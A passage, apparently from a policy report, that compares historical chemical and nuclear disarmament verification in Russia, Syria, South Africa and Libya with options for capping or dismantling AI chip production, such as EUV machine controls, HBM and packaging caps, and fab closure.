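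This test is practical because inspectors can compare the converted plant with ordinary chemical plants. But the test is relative, and removes only the advantage of having once been a weapons plant. If ordinary chemical plants become easier to adapt to weapons work, a converted plant may become easier to adapt too and still pass.

For ten years after conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The owner also reports each year on what the plant is doing. After the ten years, the Council decides what monitoring should continue.

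The Convention has a separate rule for plants that a state temporarily converts to destroy its weapons. Restarting weapons production at such a plant must take at least as long as it would at a closed plant under maintenance. Disarmament law rarely sets a minimum rebuilding time, and this one is defined by comparison with another plant rather than as a number of months. The state must demolish the converted plant once the plant has finished destroying weapons, and by year ten at the latest.

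### A converted plant at Novocheboksarsk

Russia declared 24 production facilities, more than any country except Syria. One of them, at the Khimprom chemical works in Novocheboksarsk, made roughly 15,000 tonnes of nerve agent between 1972 and 1987, more than a third of the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons Russia later declared. The works also made civilian chemicals, and Russia asked to convert the weapons buildings rather than demolish part of a working industrial site.

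After its conversion, Khimprom could keep ordinary buildings, power and transport links but not the specialized production and filling lines. The conversion rules did not require it to dismiss the people who had run those lines. To regain the capacity, a government would have had to obtain and install new specialized equipment, and inspectors would at first have had access to every room. The OPCW has not reported that any converted plant returned to weapons work.

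Closing large plants limits the ability to wage chemical war, but it can't prevent a poisoning, because a small facility can make enough agent for one. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The attack required very little agent, and the Convention's definition of a production facility excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year.

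### Syria's hangars and tunnels

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, while OPCW (2025) gives totals of 46 facilities at 26 locations. Of these, 27 were production facilities.

Syria completed the first stage in 34 days, during a civil war. On September 27, the Executive Council ordered it to make its production and filling equipment unusable by November 1. On October 31, the OPCW announced that Syria had done so at every declared plant.

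Destroying the structures took far longer. By the deadline of March 15, 2014, Syria had still not destroyed 12 facilities, seven of them reinforced aircraft hangars and five of them tunnels. Syria offered to seal them, while the United States and others insisted on demolition. In July the Council agreed that Syria would raze the hangars and permanently seal the tunnels. Inspectors returned each year to check the seals. Fighting kept them away from other sites, and they could not confirm that the last two plants had been destroyed until mid-2018, more than four years after the deadline.

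The delay in demolishing the buildings did less harm than its length suggests, because Syria had wrecked the declared equipment in the first five weeks. Without equipment, hangars and tunnels can't produce weapons, though they are useful for hiding a new production line. If Syria had been allowed to leave its equipment intact until the parties agreed on how to demolish the buildings, it would have kept working plants through much of the war.

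### The plants and weapons Syria hid

By 2014, Syria's declared chemicals had left the country, and other states later finished destroying them. But the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, and in 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah and on Khan Shaykhun, where the attack killed about 90 people.

Inspectors had known since 2014 that the declaration was unreliable. According to Al-Bab (2021), Syria had amended it 17 times by 2021 in response to their questions, and 20 issues were still open. One concerned an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production plant. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had struck the site a month earlier, then did not answer three requests for details. It also claimed that the strikes had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence in an investigation of a chemical attack.

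Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the OPCW began sending teams to Syria again in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and at least four of them might have to be declared. At that pace, visiting 100 locations would take about six years.

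Early that May, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the bombs were the type used in the two 2017 attacks and the rockets the type used at Ghouta. Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August and, in early November, identified equipment they believe was linked to the production or use of chemical weapons.

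Hammoud and Ibrahim write for Syria's state news agency, and the new government has an incentive to emphasize its predecessor's guilt. But the OPCW's May report also describes the finds, and OPCW inspectors checked the destruction. Russia urged that the findings be examined in a "depoliticised manner", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), while France thought the findings were only beginning to show how much Syria had hidden.

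Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, as saying that the Assad government had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" inspectors. The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, but the deception kept the weapons hidden for more than 12 years. Inspectors could tell from samples, interviews and records that something was missing, but they still needed a cooperative government to lead them to it. By June 2026, the new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

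Some problems remain despite Syria's cooperation. In January 2026, Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo, and in March security threats forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks. In July, member states restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021, citing "a significant change in circumstances" (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). Syria had not yet resolved every question about its declaration, but restoring its rights was a sensible reward for a government that was opening its predecessor's files.

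The Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. No state used this right in the Convention's first quarter century. A requesting state needs to know where to look, may have to reveal its intelligence, and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Even so, the rule is much stronger than one that lets the suspected state veto the search.

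### Costs, delays and the capacity that remains

Destroying the weapons was much harder than destroying the plants. The United States finished destroying its production plants around the end of 2006, within the ten-year limit, but didn't finish destroying its weapons until July 2023, after spending roughly $40 billion. Most of that money went to handling leaking munitions and lethal chemicals without harming workers or neighbors. A factory without such a stockpile should cost far less to dismantle, not counting the value of the factory itself.

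By early 2013, governments had destroyed or converted 64 of the 70 declared production facilities. The owner normally has to pay for both destruction and inspection, which makes an honest declaration expensive. Russia and Syria received foreign help to destroy their weapons, and a poor state might hide less if it expected such help from the start.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep their chemical industries, but it requires them to declare many civilian chemical plants and admit inspectors to them, because those plants could support a new weapons program. Since the old weapons plants were destroyed, a government would have to build or adapt a production line before it could make chemical weapons on a large scale. The time this adds depends on the engineers and equipment the government already has, and nobody has measured it for a modern industrial state. The time needed to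 restore a converted chip factory would be similarly uncertain.

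## Capping chip fabrication and controlling lithography machines

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires owners to destroy equipment built specially for weapons. An advanced chip fab has almost no equipment that serves only AI, so closing fabs to stop the supply of new AI chips would also harm everyone else who relies on them. Less harmful controls exist, but most are easier to undo.

### From wafer to AI chip

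Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimeters across. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, to project that pattern onto the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern and deposit material. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, so a wafer of advanced processors takes three months or more to finish. Workers then cut it into rectangles called dies.

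An H100's processor die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. A wafer has room for about 60 of these dies, perhaps 50 of them usable. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of each other to shorten the distance data travels. An H100 uses five stacks. In the last step, called packaging, a factory mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a slab of silicon that connects them.

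Inspectors could cap output at any of these stages. AI chips are hardest to single out at the processor wafer stage, because they use so few wafers. If companies add 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, they will need about 600,000 wafers at 50 chips per wafer. TSMC could process about 17 million wafers in 2024 across its old and new fabs. AI's share is much larger on the newest production lines and larger still by value. High-performance computing, which also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

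Production lines for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging mainly serve AI. AI demand has caused a memory shortage that made phones and PCs more expensive in 2026. A cap on HBM might even help phone makers by freeing wafers for ordinary memory, since a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

### The dependence on ASML

Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, while the best Chinese process in production is 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018. Much of that gap comes from lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and the best of them, called immersion machines, focus it through a film of water. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength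 of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines.

EUV light is extremely difficult to make and steer. A powerful laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and each droplet gives off a flash of EUV. Glass absorbs the light, so the machine directs it with mirrors. The mirrors come from a subsidiary of the German optics company Zeiss that ASML partly owns and that works only with ASML, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and according to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company has 5,100 suppliers across its business.

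ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. The 2025 sales brought in €11.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, or about €240 million per machine. ASML's annual sales from 2018 through 2025 add up to about 300 machines. None has legally gone to China, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure.

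ASML can't build machines fast enough to meet demand. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026), the planned supply will fall short of demand in both years.

A single EUV machine can support a large output of AI chips. The newest standard model can expose 230 wafers an hour. If it averaged half that speed and each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, it could handle 50,000 wafers a year, enough for 2.5 million H100s. In an otherwise complete fab, it could do the EUV exposures for 60,000 H100s, the breakout limit in the earlier example, in about nine days. Destroying nine tenths of the world's EUV machines would therefore hurt phone makers far more than a government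 determined to cheat.

### Six kinds of control

The reversal times below assume that the state has its chip designs and engineers. Apart from those for building fabs, they are rough judgments.

| Control | How inspectors would check | Cost outside AI | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| End EUV sales | Records at ASML and Zeiss | Slower growth in advanced chips | Over a year from delivery to chips on sale |
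| Withhold service | Repair and parts records | Falling output of all advanced chips | Weeks to months after engineers return |
| Disable machines remotely | Machine logs, site visits | Immediate loss of most advanced chips | Hours with ASML's help, otherwise unknown |
| Cap AI wafers, HBM or packaging | Resident inspectors, production records | Small | About six months |
| Convert fabs to other chips | The same, plus checks on masks | Small if the machines stay | About six months |
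| Dismantle fabs | Satellites, visits, equipment lists | Very high | Two to four years, much longer without toolmakers |

### Sales, service and remote switches

A ban on new EUV machines would be the easiest control to check, because ASML delivers only about one a week and each is the size of a bus. Inspectors could also count the mirror sets leaving Zeiss. But the ban would leave existing machines running. It would have to cover upgrades to them, because the current model processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one.

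If governments lifted the ban, a new production line would take over a year from delivery of a lithography machine to chips in the shops, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. This delay matters only for states without a working line.

Withholding service would affect existing machines too. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, and its customers depend on it for parts and specialist repairs. Nobody outside the industry knows how long an EUV fab could run without that help, but two Chinese memory makers have lost American support for other equipment. After the United States blacklisted Fujian Jinhua in 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and the company's new fab stopped work within months. YMTC lost American support in 2022 but kept operating and later expanded. A company with experienced staff and a stock of parts may therefore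 keep running for years without outside service.

The United States may soon apply this kind of pressure to China's DUV machines. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban servicing them. Like earlier export controls, the ban would give China a reason to make its own parts.

EUV machines apparently also have remote kill switches, intended mainly for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to *Building the Pause Button* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI's conclusion that in some ways the means of stopping AI already exist seems too optimistic. ASML has not published how the switches work, and an owner who expected a shutdown could first disconnect the machine from outside networks. A lock that disabled the machine unless it was regularly renewed would be harder to evade, but whoever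 controlled the renewals could stop production of most advanced phones and PCs. It would also be useless against Chinese fabs, which have no EUV machines.

### Capping and converting working fabs

Under a cap, fabs would keep making chips for phones, PCs and cars, and inspectors would check that the number of AI chips stayed below an agreed limit. They could count the wafers that enter and leave, register the masks, and compare both with the machines' logs. They could also easily tell a wafer of H100s from a wafer of phone chips by looking, because a phone processor's die is around 100 square millimeters, much smaller than an H100's.

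A designer could get around this by dividing the processor into small dies and joining them during packaging, so inspectors would have to visit packaging plants too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, yet it does about a sixth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. A cap would also have to set a performance limit for such cards or count them as AI chips.

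*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that inspectors could confirm that ordinary production contains no AI chips. They probably could, but they would need to catch even a small diversion. At 50 chips per wafer, 60,000 H100s require only 1,200 wafers, and a large TSMC fab, which starts 100,000 wafers a month, processes that many in about nine hours. The cheater would also need 300,000 HBM stacks and a packaging line, which would give inspectors more chances to detect the diversion.

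Converting a fab to make other chips may be no more permanent than a cap. TSMC has made phone processors and H100s with closely related processes on the same kinds of machines. A fab that had switched entirely to phone chips could return to AI chips by changing the masks in its lithography machines. The first AI wafers would come out after three or four months, and packaging and installing the chips might take another two. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore have a new cluster running in about half a year.

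Removing the EUV machines would make conversion much harder to reverse, but it would also limit the fab to older kinds of chip. These would be good enough for many products. Apple's 2018 phones had 7 nm processors that TSMC made without EUV, and cars mostly use even older chips. But other fabs could not quickly replace the lost output, and computers would become slower and use more power.

Destroying the lines that stack HBM and package AI chips would be a better tradeoff. It would affect phone and car production much less, and inspectors could watch the lines being destroyed, as they did with specialized chemical equipment. The delay would be moderate. TSMC bought a closed display factory in Tainan in August 2024 and was moving packaging equipment into it by the following spring. A state that also had to order the equipment might need one to two years.

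### Dismantling fabs and toolmakers

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and began volume production of 5 nm chips there in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024. TSMC had originally planned to start production there in 2024, then postponed it to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers.

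Both projects could rely on TSMC's experienced staff and on working suppliers of every machine. A state rebuilding after an agreement might have neither. But it might build a small fab for AI chips alone, accept poor yields and ignore the cost. Two years is therefore a reasonable guess for a country with Taiwan's advantages, but not a guaranteed minimum.

Fab construction is also easy to notice. Gwern, a pseudonymous American essayist, collected figures on older plants in *Slowing Moore's Law*. One Intel fab had 400,000 square feet of clean rooms, and another needed a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. Fabs also need tens of megawatts of power and large amounts of ultrapure water. Satellite images would probably reveal construction in its first months. It might be harder to tell whether a fab would make chips for AI or for cars, so the agreement should require states to declare every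 large clean room.

Closing the fabs would do severe economic damage. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the 2021 chip shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in sales, even though most fabs were running at full capacity. If governments closed only the fabs that use EUV, carmakers would lose less, and most of the losses would fall on makers of phones, PCs and servers. Owners paid about €70 billion for the EUV machines alone, if all 300 sold for the average 2025 price. PauseAI puts the price of a modern fab at $10 billion to $20 billion.

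Dismantling ASML and Zeiss's EUV factories as well would lengthen the delay more than closing any number of fabs. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for commercial production in 2019. Engineers who had built such machines before could avoid the mistakes of those 13 years, but they would still have to rebuild the production of mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts. The delay might be several years or more than a decade, and it would grow as the engineers lost practice.

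### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

A proposal from April 2026 would do all of this at once by having governments get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, systematically and under international supervision. Its author sees this as a way to avoid choosing between two bad outcomes, one in which governments watch everyone to control AI and one in which anyone can use AI to make weapons. The author argues that governments would need to watch far fewer people if there were no hardware to run dangerous AI on.

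The plan relies on the industry being concentrated. TSMC, ASML and Zeiss are all in places friendly to the United States, so a few governments could close the most important plants. The owners would be compensated, and anyone who handed in an undeclared chip would be paid, perhaps well above its value. Governments might also monitor former industry workers. The author expects other countries to follow if the United States and China agree, and sees the United States as the main obstacle. Waiting would make the plan less effective, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and better models need fewer of them.

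Gwern had made much of the industrial argument by 2012 in *Slowing Moore's Law*, whose title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern asks whether governments could delay computer emulations of human brains by regulating fabs, without claiming that they should. Many suppliers feed into the fabs and countless products come out, but only a few companies run them, so Gwern compares the fabs to the knot in a bow tie. Gwern also predicted that rising costs would keep the number of companies small. This has held up well, since only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete to make the most advanced processors.

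Gwern describes several accidents to show how fragile such an industry is. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dropped for less than a tenth of a second. The fab needed two days to recover fully, and the world's output of flash memory for the quarter fell by an estimated 7.5%. Floods in Thailand in 2011 struck plants that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and prices took about two years to return to their earlier level, though mergers among the manufacturers reduced competition at the time and may also have kept prices high. In each case the owners started repairs immediately, so the accidents show that production is easy to interrupt but are little evidence of how long a government could keep it from resuming.

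Gwern doubted that China would agree to a limit, since its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international rules. That objection still applies, and there is now another. If governments dismantled every EUV fab but no others, China's 7 nm plants would be among the most advanced in the world. The United States would probably not accept that, and China would probably not close its own plants if foreign companies could rebuild theirs first.

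The 2026 proposal is also vague about how much to dismantle. It suggests that consumers would lose little if chip technology went back a decade, because phones and laptops have not improved much. But that would not return AI to its level of a decade ago. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip made on a 12 nm process, is about an eighth as fast as an H100 in 16-bit training, so a state could match 60,000 H100s with about 480,000 V100s. The V100s would draw more than three times as much power, which would make the cluster easier to find, but a fab could make them without an EUV machine. The proposal also mentions closing mines that supply the industry, which would affect far more than AI chips.

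### Older machines and China's own tools

The most important way around EUV controls is multipatterning with DUV machines, which chipmakers already use. A DUV machine can't print the finest 7 nm patterns in one step, so the fab splits them among several masks and exposes the wafer repeatedly. This takes longer than EUV, and small alignment errors spoil more of the chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, on a 7 nm process without EUV, and PauseAI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s. SMIC uses similar methods for Huawei's AI chips.

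Those inefficiencies matter commercially but would not stop a government. Huawei's Ascend 910B provides 0.35 H100-equivalents, so about 170,000 of them would match 60,000 H100s. If SMIC got 30 working dies from each wafer, it would need fewer than 6,000 wafers, probably no more than two weeks' production on its 7 nm lines. A cap must therefore cover DUV fabs that can reach 7 nm. That would add many more machines to the cap, since Low and colleagues count about 180 DUV machines of all kinds imported by China alone between 2021 and 2024.

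China is also starting to make its own DUV lithography machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing them. These are immersion machines, and the first were due to reach SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Slashdot names the manufacturer as Shanghai Yuliangsheng and says some critical parts still come from Japan. James puts output at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

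Only weeks before the news, Low and colleagues had forecast Chinese immersion DUV for the mid-2030s. They were forecasting large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, so a few machines that chipmakers have yet to qualify do not refute the forecast, although some coverage treated the news as a refutation. The news does suggest that China is moving quickly. The Financial Times had reported in 2025 that mass production of Yuliangsheng's machine might begin in 2027 at the earliest. Large-scale commercial use is also too demanding a milestone for an arms control agreement, because a state that wants one forbidden cluster needs only a few working machines and does not have to make a profit.

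China is much further behind in EUV. A government project involving Huawei had built a prototype by 2025, partly from components salvaged from older ASML machines. People in the project said building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips. The project aims to make chips with it in 2028, though James reports that 2030 is considered more realistic.

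Low and colleagues expect commercial use much later. Starting from 2025, they add the 12 to 14 years ASML needed to get from a prototype to large-scale production, which gives 2037 to 2039. This estimate is based on only one company, so it is a starting point more than a prediction. China can skip approaches that didn't work for ASML, such as its early attempt to make the light from xenon instead of tin. China also has generous state funding, and AI may speed up the engineering. But China's suppliers have less experience, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic lithography machines when they can get ASML's.

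In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented its own EUV light source. It produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while high-volume production requires about 250 or more. The company promises a commercial version within three to five years. South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) were unimpressed. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. China has also built a machine that draws circuits with an electron beam, but according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* it is too slow for mass production.

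A state might not need new machines if it had stockpiled enough finished parts. The 1,200 wafers for 60,000 H100s would fit in 48 standard carriers, which roughly one truck could hold. Stored wafers need no power, and no satellite could find them. Huawei reportedly obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. A declaration that listed only finished AI chips would omit such a stockpile. Inspectors would also have to count stored wafers, loose dies and HBM, starting before the cap took effect.

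### Whether fabs give the longest warning

Dismantling fabs adds more warning time than any other hardware measure if a state has no AI chips and cannot buy any. Such a state could reassemble a cluster in weeks and might restore a large power supply in months, but it would need two years or more to build a fab. If satellites detected the construction after six months and the first chips were running after 30 months, the other parties would have two years to respond, four times the 180 days they needed in the earlier example. Under a production cap, the state could have its chips running six months after it expelled the inspectors.

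A large hidden stock of chips would cancel this advantage, just as it would cancel the gain from destroying declared chips. Closing the fabs would at least stop the stock from growing, and chips in use would gradually fail, though chips in storage might last much longer.

A state that had dismantled its own fabs could still restart frontier AI development within months if a country outside the agreement sold it chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would all have to take part, because a treaty between the United States and China could not bind them.

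The order of the steps also matters. Governments could first ban EUV sales and cap HBM and packaging, which would cost other industries little, while inspectors search for undeclared chips and wafers. If the search left several hundred thousand H100-equivalents unaccounted for, closing the fabs would be enormously expensive and would barely increase the minimum time needed to build a forbidden model. If it left only a few thousand, destroying the HBM and packaging lines might add a year or more while phone factories kept running.

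## Ending whole weapons programs in South Africa, Libya and Iraq

A state that gave up its AI chips, data centers and fabs together would close a whole program, including the budgets, teams and suppliers that sustain it. South Africa, Iraq and Libya each ended a nuclear weapons program between 1989 and 2003. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, they are the three major cases in which international inspectors systematically checked the result. Kelley worked as an inspector in all three countries and warns that they provide no single template. South Africa dismantled its weapons alone and invited inspectors afterward. Libya negotiated its disarmament with the United States and Britain. After Iraq lost a war, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm.

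| | South Africa | Libya | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed | Six nuclear devices and parts of a seventh | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | Chemical and biological weapons, missiles, an unfinished nuclear program |
| Who got rid of it | South Africa, in secret | Mostly the United States, which shipped it out | Inspectors, bombers, and Iraq itself in secret |
| What remained | Weapons uranium, staff, machine tools | Uranium concentrate, staff | Scientists, some documents, civilian industry |
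| How outsiders checked | Plant records, leftover parts, visits | Suppliers' records, samples, interviews | Intrusive inspections, then a search under occupation |
| Rebuilding time | One to two years with the uranium, much longer without | Many years without foreign suppliers | From weeks for simple biological agents to years for a nuclear bomb |

Most of these rebuilding times are rough judgments. Only the Iraqi figures for chemical and biological weapons come from an official investigation.

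### South Africa's secret dismantling

South Africa enriched the uranium for its weapons in a pilot plant near Pretoria. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, reports that the whole program cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. President F. W. de Klerk asked for a dismantling plan soon after taking office in September 1989. The military threat that had justified the weapons was fading, and joining the NPT was likely to ease the country's isolation.

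South Africa closed its enrichment plant in February 1990, and crews began taking apart the first nuclear device that July. They melted down the uranium and cut, melted or blew up the sensitive parts. De Klerk appointed a retired academic to audit the work, but no foreigners observed it. South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991. The last weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of September 5, ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect.

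South Africa did not mention a weapons program in its first inventory, the Belfer Center notes. Stumpf argued that the NPT applies only going forward, so the country did not have to reveal weapons it had already dismantled. The inventory did include enough highly enriched uranium metal for six weapons. Forden (2022), a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, told a Wilton Park conference that this apparently made the inspectors suspicious, but their mandate was to verify amounts, not past uses.

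De Klerk revealed the program to parliament on March 24, 1993, a year before majority rule. A week before the speech, he had ordered staff to destroy the program's documents, and they finished the day before he spoke. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000 and reports a later explanation that the government wanted to prevent any successor from reconstructing the technology.

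### Reconstructing the uranium accounts

The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had made more weapons uranium than it declared. Their first check compared what went into the enrichment plant with what came out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

The depleted uranium waste was the hardest material to account for. It filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 in total than the weapons material, but the operators had never measured it precisely because it was worth little. Suppose a plant records 400 tonnes of waste as 0.40% uranium-235 when the true figure is 0.39%. Its records then overstate the uranium-235 in the waste by 40 kg. Outside analysts usually estimate that one South African device contained about 55 kg of weapons uranium, so an error of a hundredth of a percentage point could hide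 most of the uranium needed for a device.

For the second check, inspectors used thousands of operating records, including those for shutdowns, to estimate how much the plant could have produced. A runaway chemical reaction had stopped the plant in August 1979, and the plant produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Inspectors who assumed continuous operation would have suspected a large hidden stock. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) stresses how much the work depended on South African help with access to closed plants and old records.

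The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), written after 22 inspection missions, concluded that the declared amount was consistent with both checks. To check the weapons, inspectors compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with construction logs and handwritten dismantling lists. They had no dismantling records for the first device, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the experiments used. The IAEA therefore said only that it had found "no indication" of remaining sensitive parts.

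That was enough for the UN General Assembly to lift its sanctions in October 1993, although inspectors did not measure the last drum of low-enriched uranium until 2011. Forden takes this as proof that governments judge disarmament politically, by asking whether a state has made a strategic decision to give up its program. The timing supports Forden's view, though governments would have had much less evidence if South Africa had also shredded the plant's operating records.

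The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if it met any of three tests: nobody could still measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, nobody could recognize its function, or restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. They applied a similar standard to two underground test shafts, which South African crews filled with sand and plugged with reinforced concrete while inspectors watched. The third test gives negotiators a sensible stopping point, because more thorough destruction adds no rebuilding time once replacing an item is quicker than restoring it. Shredding an AI chip would meet that test, but removing its power supply would not.

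The same inspectors advised South Africa to destroy its remaining sensitive drawings and to keep the archive for only three more months in case questions came up. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is to analyze the evidence thoroughly before destroying any of it. Verification and irreversibility conflict here, because papers that help an inspector confirm what existed may also help someone rebuild it. A sealed archive that the inspectors and the country could open only together would be a reasonable compromise, at least until the inspectors had finished.

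### What South Africa kept

South Africa kept its weapons uranium under IAEA inspection. According to press reports, it still had about 220 kg in 2015, despite American efforts to persuade the government to give it up. The machine tools that had shaped bomb parts were put to commercial use.

With the stored uranium and some of the former staff, a government could perhaps have built a crude device in one to two years. The program's weapons factory had taken 19 months to complete its first device, from opening in May 1981 to December 1982. Without the uranium, the government would also have needed another enrichment plant. Construction of the original plant began in 1971, and the plant had not produced enough uranium for one device until the second half of 1979. Experience would have made a second attempt faster, but enrichment would still have taken most of the time.

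South Africa destroyed the devices but kept the uranium, so it gave up most of the delay that disarmament could have added to rebuilding. Other governments accepted this because they trusted the new South Africa and because inspectors would notice if the uranium disappeared. Libya was not trusted in the same way, and Kelley notes that the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

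### Libya's purchased program

Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. On December 19, it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Kelley describes the nuclear program as already failing.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) shows how little Libya had achieved in two decades. In the 1980s, a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they never got it to work. In 1984, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya enrichment technology, but a Libyan official turned it down as too demanding. Libya later bought from Khan's black-market network. It tested one centrifuge successfully in 2000, then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Large shipments of parts arrived from December 2002, but without rotors,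 the fast-spinning central part of a centrifuge. The network also supplied a bomb design. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the design and concluded that the country could not have made the components.

In January 2004, an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and key equipment to the United States. A ship followed in March with roughly a thousand tons more, including missiles. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) mentions Libyan centrifuges among the equipment sent to the United States that year. Russia took back fresh reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium. Less than three months after the announcement, the most important equipment was out of Libya's reach and held by people who could study it, so nobody had to rely on a Libyan record of its destruction.

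The Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that Libya gave inspectors prompt access but could not always produce adequate documents. The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if the evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. The IAEA used the stronger wording for Libya's account of the large centrifuge order, because inspectors had payment and shipping records and could interview members of the network. It used the weaker wording for Libya's account of the 1980s work. Suppliers' records can thus make up for gaps in the owner's files, and they could do the same for AI chips.

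Even before the removal, Libya was "still years away" from producing significant quantities of enriched uranium, according to Gary Samore of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in Islamweb's *Libya Refined a Small Amount of Plutonium in Nuclear Program*. To start again, Libya would have needed another foreign supplier, and Khan's network was collapsing. Libya had kept its staff, but they had never run an enrichment plant. The case is weak evidence that capability decays, because Libya had acquired so little of it.

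Two problems remained after the equipment was gone. The network had distributed many of its designs as computer files, and in August 2004 the IAEA still needed to verify that Libya had not passed on the warhead design, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over*. Libya's chemical declaration was also incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had hidden.

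### The lesson of Gaddafi's fall

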